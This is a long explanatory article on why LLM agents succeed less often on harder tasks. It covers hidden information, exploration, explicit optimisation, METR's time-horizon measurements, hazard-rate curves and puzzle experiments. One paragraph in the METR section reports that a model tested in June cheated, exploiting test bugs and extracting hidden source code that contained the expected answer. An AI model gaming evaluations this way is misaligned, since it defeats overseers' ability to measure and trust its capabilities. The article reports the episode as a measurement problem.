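# Why LLM agents succeed less often on harder tasks: hidden information, exploration and explicit optimisation

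## What makes a task hard for an LLM agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a vast amount of text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Agents now write software, search the web, analyse data and operate other programs, sometimes for hours without human help. Their success rate varies between tasks, but not in the order of difficulty a human expert would expect.

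For example, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations from current theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, for under three dollars each on average. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked the same model to find things out by experiment, such as the strength of an acid or the focal length of a lens. It succeeded on about 36% of the tasks, though most were textbook experiments. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory tasks also required the model to steer a simulated robot arm, and errors in handling the apparatus caused most of its failed runs. The model also worked at medium reasoning effort on the laboratory tasks and maximum effort on the physics. Still, the difficulty of the science clearly does not explain the gap.

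The physics problems also took several steps in order and plenty of tool use. One asks for a quantity in black-hole physics called the Page time. A solver has to find a paper that treats a similar case in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, write a numerical script that handles difficulties at the end points, and read off the answer. Someone who co-wrote the original paper needed about a day. But everything that determines the answer is in the prompt, the published literature or the model's own memory, and even without web access GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems. The only problem it missed with web access gave a curve and asked for the differential equation that produces it, which the setter had started from. One problem proves little, and the wording was slightly tricky, but it is suggestive that the miss came on a problem where the setter knew something that the solver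 did not.

### How an agent works and how to score it

Chandra and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs a model in a loop. Codex assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final message, which ends the loop, or requests a tool call, which is one action through an interface, such as a search, a database query or a piece of code. Codex carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times.

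Software like Codex is the agent's harness, which supplies the model's tools, memory and budget. The harness has to manage memory because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in and produce at once. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may leave out a detail from the tenth tool call that the two-hundredth depends on.

A run is one complete attempt at a task, including all its actions and observations. The success rate is the share of runs that meet the whole goal; partial progress is a separate measure. Success depends on the state of the world at the end of the run, not on the agent's closing message. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

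Models behave differently from run to run, so testers often repeat a task. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k runs. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ. For p = 75% and k = 3, these chances are about 98% and 42%, respectively.

Two agents with the same success rate can fail for different reasons. Suppose both succeed 50% of the time. One solves half the tasks every time and the other half never, so its pass@3 (the chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts) is 50%. The other solves every task half the time, so its pass@3 is 87.5%. The first agent lacks something that half the tasks require, while the second can do all of them, but unreliably. The average success rate hides this difference, which is one reason the UK AI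 Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* recommends examining the records of runs as well as the pass rate. Engineers at Anthropic also point out that an agent test measures a whole system, not just the model, so a time limit or the hardware can change the result.

### Acting without seeing everything

The standard mathematical description of this situation is older than language models. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot can see only what is in front of it, so it has to combine that with what it remembers to work out where it is.

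At step t, the world is in state sₜ. The agent takes an action aₜ, and the world moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability T(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The agent then receives an observation oₜ₊₁, whose probability depends on the new state and the action. A reward function R gives the reward for each action in each state, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. If observations always revealed the state, the agent could choose its action from the current state alone. In a partially observed decision process, different states can produce the same observation, so the agent needs its memory of earlier actions and observations to tell them apart.

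An agent's policy, π, is the rule by which it picks its actions. For LLM agents, *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) writes the history as hₜ = (g, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), where g is the goal in plain language, and the choice of action as aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ), which means that the agent draws its next action from probabilities that depend on the whole history. This history is Bolin's growing prompt in mathematical notation. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the older way of training a language model, where the prompt is the entire state and the episode ends after the model answers once. A problem is in its written-out form when the prompt states it completely and the model answers once, and in its agentic form when the model has to solve it by acting.

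An ideal agent would boil its history down to a belief b, a probability for every possible state. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum predicts which state the world is probably in now. The factor O gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The agent loop doesn't compute b, so an LLM agent has to do the equivalent by reading its own history well or by writing a program to do it.

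### Four demands in one shop

A "harder" task usually combines at least four things: more dependent steps, hidden facts, the need to choose what to investigate, and the need to find the best overall plan. A small shop can illustrate them one at a time. This example is similar to but simpler than the stockrooms in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which generates simulated businesses from mathematical problems with known solutions.

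An agent orders tea for a shop and can see all the information it needs. A table lists the demand over the next four weeks: 14, 7, 12 and 9 packets. Tea comes in boxes of ten, the shop starts with none, and each week the agent must order the fewest boxes that cover that week's demand. Two boxes in week 1 leave 6 packets over. One box in each later week leaves 9, then 7, then 8. The arithmetic is easy, but each order depends on what was left over from the previous week. If the agent records 7 leftover packets instead of 6 after week 1, it orders nothing in week 2 and the shop runs one packet short. The dependency depth of a task is the number of steps in its longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. Here it is four, and over a year it would be 52. Adding ten other products makes the task eleven times as large but no deeper, because the orders for one product don't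 depend on the orders for another. An agent with a code tool can also work through the whole chain in one call, unless it has to submit each order before the next week begins.

If the agent loses the table but gets a free query that returns the demand for one product, demand becomes hidden state, a fact that determines the right action and that the agent can learn only by acting. The ordering rule is the same, but the agent now has to notice that it lacks the demand figures, make the query and use the reply. This is harder when the missing information isn't obvious. In Shen and colleagues' hardware store, the agent sees a forecast for each part, and the forecast can be wrong. For one component it reads 1, 5, 2, 5, 1, 2 over six days, while true demand is 2, 3, 3, 4, 2, 2. An agent that orders from the forecast has made a premature commitment, a binding choice before it has the information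 it needs, and checking its arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

When queries are free, an agent can ask about everything, but when they cost money it must decide which ones are worth buying. Suppose each query costs 5 dollars, and the shop buys cocoa at 3 dollars a packet and sells it at 5. Unsold packets spoil at the end of the week. Demand is either 10 or 30 packets, with equal probability. Without a query, the best order is 10 packets, which earns a certain 20 dollars. Ordering 30 would either earn 60 dollars or lose 40, an average profit of 10. An agent that knows the demand earns 60 or 20 dollars, an average of 40. The query is therefore worth up to 20 dollars, and the agent should buy it. For coffee, with the same prices and a demand of 19 or 21 packets, the query is worth only 2 dollars by the same calculation. That is less than it costs, so the agent should not buy it.

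This is the balance between exploration, acting to gain information, and exploitation, acting on what one already knows. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that, in general, every action does some of both. Suppose the shop had no query tool. An order of 10 packets of cocoa sells out whether demand is 10 or 30, so the agent still assigns each a probability of one half. An order of 11 leaves one packet over if demand is 10 and sells out if it is 30, so the agent learns which is true. This order lowers the expected profit by 50 cents, but if demand stays at the same level, the information is worth an average of 20 dollars in every later week. The agent has to think of this experiment itself, because its instructions don't include ordering an eleventh packet.

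Research requires the same thing on a larger scale. Chandra and colleagues note that in physics a concrete calculation comes late, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and made that question computable. In their experience, which they say they cannot quantify, current agents are poor at dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding a simpler one that is still worth solving.

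The last version returns the full demand table and adds a storage limit. The shop can hold 30 items at the start of each week, and the agent plans for two weeks. Tea and coffee earn 2 dollars a packet, and customers would buy enough of them to fill the storage every week. Gift boxes earn 5 dollars each, but they arrive only in the first week and sell only in the second, when customers want 20. An agent that maximises each week's earnings separately fills the storage with tea and coffee both weeks and earns 120 dollars. Each gift box takes up one place for two weeks, which costs 4 dollars in lost sales, and brings in 5. With x gift boxes the total is 120 + x, so the best plan takes all 20 and earns 140 dollars. If the boxes earned 3 dollars each, the best plan would take none, even though a box would still earn more than a packet of tea or coffee.

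This is explicit optimisation, which means stating an objective, the choices and the constraints, then finding the best allowed combination. Although the agent has all the facts and plans only two weeks, the task is hard because the best choice for week 1 depends on week 2. A solver program can do the search, but only after the agent has recognised that both weeks share the same limited shelf space and has written that down correctly.

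### What would tell the causes apart

Managing a real stockroom involves all four demands at once, so an agent's failure there does not show which one caused it. Changing one demand at a time can identify the cause.

| Demand | Change to the shop task | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | Plan 52 weeks instead of four | The demand table is in view, and the ordering rule is fixed |
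| Hidden state | Replace the table with free queries | Products, weeks and ordering rule |
| Choosing what to investigate | Charge for queries, or list the ones worth buying | The hidden facts |
| Explicit optimisation | Add the storage limit, or hand over the finished plan | The demand table is in view, and the number of weeks is fixed |

Giving the agent the list or the plan is an oracle condition, a test in which the agent receives something it would normally have to find or work out. If success rises sharply, the agent lacked that piece. The agent may also have lacked it if success stays the same, because an agent that can neither find the demand nor plan around the shelf may gain nothing from receiving only the list or only the plan.

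The changes are also hard to separate. Hiding the table removes information from the prompt, but it also lengthens the run by adding a tool call for every product, and either could cause a fall in success. Shen and colleagues partly address this by posing the same problem in three forms. In the first, the model gets the complete problem and answers once. In the second, it gets all the numbers at the start but must act week by week through the tools. In the third, it must also use the tools to find the numbers. The step from the first form to the second isolates the effect of acting in a changing world, and the step from the second to the third adds the effect of having to find information. Because that last step also adds tool calls, a stricter control would require the same calls while leaving the numbers in the prompt.

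A test that accepts only the best plan, which earns 140 dollars, counts a plan with ten gift boxes as a failure even though it earns 130. Shen and colleagues instead use a scale on which a simple default policy scores 0 and the best plan possible with full information scores 1. If the default is the 120-dollar plan, the plan with ten boxes scores 0.5. When gathering information lowers the agent's score, even a perfect agent may fall short of 1.

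Some studies plot agents' success against the time a skilled person needs, which covers realistic tasks but mixes all four demands. Others run controlled experiments that vary one demand or give the agent something it was missing, usually in artificial settings. Records of failed runs, benchmarks that ask for the best plan under constraints, and data from real work show what goes wrong when the demands occur together.

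## How success falls with task length, and the models that describe the curve

The best-known measurements of how agents perform on longer tasks come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

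### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A one-minute task is to find a simple fact on Wikipedia. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster without changing what it does. A program scores each task.

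METR then paid professionals to do the tasks and timed them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average and generally worked with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

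These people were experts in the field but new to the particular job. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, but may take someone who knows the code a few minutes.

On the agents' side, METR puts each model in a harness and launches six runs per task, each of which passes or fails. It then fits a curve to the results. In the notation of a statistical note from METR (2026), slightly rearranged, the chance of success on a task of human time t is

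P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since t = h makes the fraction one half, and β controls how steeply success falls. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. With β = 1, a model succeeds on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and on 20% of tasks four times as long. The horizon for any other success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). On a logarithmic time axis, the curve has the S shape of a logistic function.

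A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what came before. So tasks that are longer in METR's sense tend to have greater dependency depth and more hidden facts.

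### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025 the leading model in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released since 2019 and found that the horizon of the best ones had doubled about every seven months. Horizons at an 80% success rate were about a fifth as long but grew at a similar speed. The team attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to their mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

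Within a year, too few of the tasks were hard enough for the best models. METR's revised suite of January 2026 had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, it fails too few to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR later warned that the suite's results above 16 hours were unreliable.

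Cheating also made the horizon hard to measure when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden shortcuts. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The resulting horizon depended so heavily on how METR detected and scored such runs that it meant little.

METR's current figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). On new and much longer tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons double about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate. The rise from about an hour to 27 hours in 20 months implies a roughly similar doubling time of about four months, although the two horizons were measured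 on different sets of tasks.

The update also included work that a program cannot score, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are improving at this kind of work too. On test design, METR now places newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", where a year ago models were "clearly below" it.

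These results count against reading the horizon simply as the amount of work an agent can do before it breaks down. Scoring an argument is presumably much shorter work than a 27-hour software task, so length is unlikely to be what makes it hard. The report's explanation is how models are trained. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many times and successful attempts make similar behaviour more likely. This works best when a program can quickly tell which attempts succeeded. An agent writing software can also check its work during the task, because it can run its code, see an error and try again. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, some of which give a running score, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

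Horizons also differ greatly between fields with more and less checkable answers. METR (2026) said in January that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw poorly. Those ratios are nearly a year old, but they still show that an agent doesn't have the same horizon in every field.

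### The trend is firmer than the numbers

METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are noisy. In a statistical note, METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated, because some of those tasks rank among the longest only through measurement error. Correcting for this might lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though the correction is very uncertain.

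METR's decision to average only the successful human attempts has the opposite effect, lowering the measured horizons. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken them longer than that, but the average excludes their attempt. METR argues that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) counted the failed attempts, which raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Accounting for the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

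The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, as expected. If every human time is overestimated by a factor of two, so is every model's horizon, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. Only an error whose relative size varies with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler raises one such possibility, which the public data cannot settle. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look too short and mean that the true growth is even faster than reported.

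The set of tasks matters more. When METR moved from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The conclusion that models are improving very fast on this kind of task is therefore solid, though any estimate that a particular model can do 27 hours of work is rough. The shape of the decline in success with task length is more important here than the exact number, because it might help explain why agents fail.

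### Many steps, each with a small chance of failure

The simplest explanation treats a task as a chain of n steps. The agent gets each step right with probability p, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the agent succeeds with probability pⁿ.

In the tea shop, each week's order depends on the previous week's leftovers. An agent that handles each week correctly 99% of the time completes four weeks without error 96% of the time and a full year 59% of the time. At 95% per week, the figures are 81% and 7%. A four-point difference in weekly reliability, which is hard to detect in a short test, becomes a 52-point difference over a year.

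Success falls to 50% when n = ln 2 / (−ln p), which is 69 steps for p = 99% and 693 steps for p = 99.9%. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore lets the agent complete a chain ten times as long with the same 50% chance of success. Repairing errors works as well as avoiding them. If an agent makes an error on one step in 100 but repairs nine out of ten errors, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong. This fits Kwa and colleagues' account of models adapting better to their mistakes.

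Real tasks don't come with numbered steps, so one can let the steps shrink and speak of a hazard rate: the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that this rate is constant for each agent. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

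where T is the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, with T as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This answers a natural question about horizons, namely why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

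Solving for t gives a horizon of T · log₂(1/q) at success rate q. At T = 27 hours, the 80% horizon is about 8.7 hours, the 90% horizon 4.1 hours and the 99% horizon 23 minutes. From 90% upward, cutting the failure rate tenfold also cuts the horizon about tenfold. A person who needs the work to be right 99 times in 100 could hand over only tasks up to about a seventieth as long as the 50% horizon.

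Ord had reasonable grounds for the idea. The curve has one adjustable number for each agent instead of METR's two, and by eye it fitted the results of six agents about equally well. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord quotes an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, and the difference from the prediction is within the noise. The curve also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons grew at the same speed, because halving the hazard rate doubles both. If the curve were right, it would suggest that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from errors.

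Even then, the human results did not fit a constant hazard rate. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks that take 1.5 hours. A constant hazard rate would put their success at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was above 20%.

### A falling hazard rate

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard rate change with task length. Ord accepted the result within weeks, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The curve is the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

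S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)ᵏ).

When the shape k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula becomes Ord's. The rate rises when k is above 1, as for a part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1, as for a product whose defective copies break in the first week. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. At that value, each doubling of length lowers the hazard rate by about a quarter.

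A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would have been weak evidence. Ord found it convincing that k was significantly below 1 for every model. Newer models had a lower hazard rate at every task length, but the rate fell with length in much the same way as for older models. For people, k was about 0.37, so if a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the agent would be more reliable on short tasks and the person more likely to finish very long ones. Ord had earlier noted that the human pattern might simply reflect pooling results from people of different ability.

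Changing the curve's shape greatly changes its predictions away from the 50% point. The table applies three curves to a 50% horizon of 27 hours. For METR's logistic curve it uses β = 1, which is close to the value calculated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes and 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at four times the horizon (108 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
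| Constant hazard rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 20% |
| Logistic in log time, β = 1 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 20% |

These figures are illustrations, since the curve shapes come from older models and the 27 hours from the newest. On tasks much longer than the horizon, the second and third curves both predict higher success rates than a constant hazard rate would. But their estimates of the task length that an agent completes 99% of the time differ by a factor of 12. Using the fitted curves, Ord puts this factor at about 20 and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. The logistic curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible before considering the data, so the choice between them remains open. In METR's comparison of several curves, both predicted unseen results about equally well.

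More data of the same kind would not settle the question soon. METR's January note on limitations estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks had a broken scoring program, no agent could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Failures on the easiest tasks also distort the middle of the curve. Agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute or two, and METR's formula can fit these failures only by making the whole curve shallower. METR tested the effect by replacing Claude Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though none of its results had got worse.

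### Random slips or particular tasks

The data don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, perhaps by becoming familiar with it, although Ord's title refers to hazard rates that decline "as a task goes on". METR records whether a run passed, but nobody timed when each run went wrong. The curve compares success on short tasks with success on other, longer tasks. Reading it as the history of a single run requires assuming that the first hour of an eight-hour task carries the same risk of failure as a one-hour task.

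A mix of two kinds of task can also produce this curve, even if the agent has a constant hazard rate on each kind. Suppose each kind makes up half the tasks at every length, and the agent succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks of the first kind and 10% of the second, or 50% overall. At two hours it succeeds on 81% and 1%, or 41% overall. At four hours it succeeds on 66% and almost none, or 33% overall. With a single constant hazard rate, the overall success rates would have been 50%, 25% and 6%. The pooled hazard rate falls with task length because nearly all the successes on longer tasks are of the first kind, which has the lower hazard rate. Ord described this effect in a 2025 footnote as a reason why the hazard rate might be constant on every task but not in the pooled results.

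With a smooth spread of tasks, the match can be exact. Let the hazard rate λ vary between tasks with probability density Te^(−λT), so that low rates are common and high ones rare. The average chance of success at length t is then

∫ Te^(−λT) · e^(−λt) dλ = T/(T + t) = 1 / (1 + t/T),

with the integral taken over all positive rates. This is METR's curve with β = 1. So a chart of success against length, however precise, cannot distinguish an agent that gets safer during a run from one that has a fixed hazard rate on each task and finds some tasks much more dangerous than others.

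METR looked at repeated runs of GPT-5, released in August 2025, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model's 50% time horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so its success rate on such tasks was near 50%. It solved about a third of the tasks every time, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR found that GPT-5's six runs either all passed or all failed on about two thirds of the tasks. The runs would have agreed far less often if GPT-5 had failed through random slips that were equally likely on all tasks of the same length. With a 50% chance of success on each run, all six would pass on one task in 64 and all six would fail on another one in 64, so the results would vary on 97% of tasks. Allowing for the range of task lengths changes little, because a constant hazard rate would make all six runs agree less than 7% of the time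 even on the 90-minute tasks.

The pattern also appears in other models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. If the outcome of each run depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs by one model on the same task should have all succeeded or all failed. That share is high because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given model. The actual share was 83%, so something about the combination of model and task, other than the task's length, largely determines the outcome before the run begins.

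This is evidence against random slips as the main cause of failure near the horizon, though they may well explain the third of tasks on which GPT-5's results varied. Six failures in a row don't prove that a task is out of reach, since an agent with a 5% chance of success per run would fail all six about 74% of the time. Nor do they show that the agent lacks a technique, because an agent that knows the technique will also fail every time if it always makes the same wrong assumption. In the hardware store with the misleading forecast, an agent that never checks the forecast will place the wrong order on every run, whether the plan covers six days or sixty.

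Retrying helps much less than it would if failures were independent slips. With GPT-5's split of tasks into thirds (always solved, never solved and sometimes solved), and assuming it solves the last third half the time, one attempt solves 50% of tasks. Three attempts solve only 62.5%, compared with 87.5% under independent slips, and no number of attempts solves more than two thirds. After three failures on the same task, a fourth attempt has about a 6% chance of working, whereas under independent slips it would still have a 50% chance. After a few failures it therefore makes more sense to change something, such as the information the agent has or how the task is divided, than to run it again. Successful retries are also useful only if someone can tell which run succeeded. METR has a scoring program for that, but most people handing work to an agent do not.

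More direct evidence that length is only a stand-in for difficulty comes from Nguyen and Fithian, who found that METR's tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. If the number of steps made these tasks hard, success should fall steadily as they get longer. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent with a horizon of 8 minutes would succeed on 84% of 2-minute tasks and 7% of 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, human time predicts difficulty well on METR's software tasks, but not on every set of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance software jobs, the price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, yet METR notes that price did not correlate with a model's success.

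Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messier", such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Success rose over time at a similar pace on the more and less messy tasks, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Several of these features resemble the demands in the shop examples, but METR didn't vary them one at a time.

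## Controlled tests that lengthen the chain of dependent steps

Puzzles can isolate the effect of a longer chain better than METR's varied tasks. For example, adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi lengthens the solution without changing the rules. The solver can still see everything it needs, so hidden information can't explain a drop in success.

### The dispute over puzzles in 2025

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran this experiment in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models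 got each puzzle in its written-out form and had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini solved the small puzzles, did worse as the puzzles grew, and solved none beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Versions of the same models that didn't write out long reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, did worse on medium ones, and also solved none of the largest. Near the size at which they failed, the reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles grew, although most were well below their output limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

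Alex Lawsen's reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributed the models' failures to the test instead. It argued that the models had run into output limits, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that solution length is a poor guide to difficulty. It questioned whether such tests can distinguish reasoning from the ability to write out long answers. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

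The reply was right about some of the largest puzzles. The models could produce at most 64,000 tokens, the units in which they read and write text. At about five tokens per move, a list for 12 disks takes some 20,000 tokens, but a list for 14 takes over 80,000. The prompt also told models to write out the complete list for every solution they considered, which made them reach the limit sooner. In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Towers of more than 12 disks and the larger versions of a river-crossing puzzle, which need a boat for four people but provided one for three.

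Output limits don't explain the failures at eight disks, though. The full list of 255 moves takes only about 1,300 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its word choice turned off, and it still collapsed, in some puzzles earlier than with the randomness on.

The positions of the errors don't fit a small, constant chance of error per move, although that would also look like a collapse. If such a chance put the first error at move 40 on average, a model would get through the 31 moves for five disks a little under half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. The same model made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, yet went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It also failed a river crossing that takes only 11 moves, usually making its first error by about the fourth.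 Shojaee and colleagues suspect that river crossings of that size are rarer on the web, so the models had seen fewer of them in training. The two sides largely agree that the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques et al., 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 on an agentic version of the Tower of Hanoi, in which they moved one disk per tool call. After each call, the models saw the new position and all their earlier moves, and the software blocked illegal moves. They didn't have to work out where the disks were or write out a long list of moves. Their success still collapsed, and it did so at fewer disks than when the same models wrote out the whole solution at once.

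The agents failed by going in circles. They kept returning to positions they had already visited, and with eight disks they then continued the same way as before about 40% of the time. No legal move in this puzzle makes the goal unreachable, so the agents could still have recovered, unlike in a chain of steps where one mistake ruins the whole attempt.

The experiment is small, with one game and one run per setting. The agents didn't use extended reasoning, so reasoning models may not loop in the same way. Writing the whole solution at once may also be easier than it looks, because a model can recite a well-known one from its training data.

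### Following a plan that is already given

Neither side had cleanly separated finding a plan from carrying it out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) did so with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Each total depends on the previous one, just as each tea order depended on last week's leftovers.

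Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet for the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B answering without written working, the chance of having every total correct so far fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would have reached turn 69 before its chance fell that low. Part of the reason is that accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the new number properly to its previous total, whether or not that total was right.

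As a run gets longer, its history grows and contains more of the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these two effects by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, choosing what share of these were wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, which is an effect of length alone, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

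This would make the hazard rate rise during a run, a change that METR's pooled results could not reveal.

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models ran with long reasoning switched on. At turn 100, they were about equally accurate whether the history was all correct or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern, or that it may have helped that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn began afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

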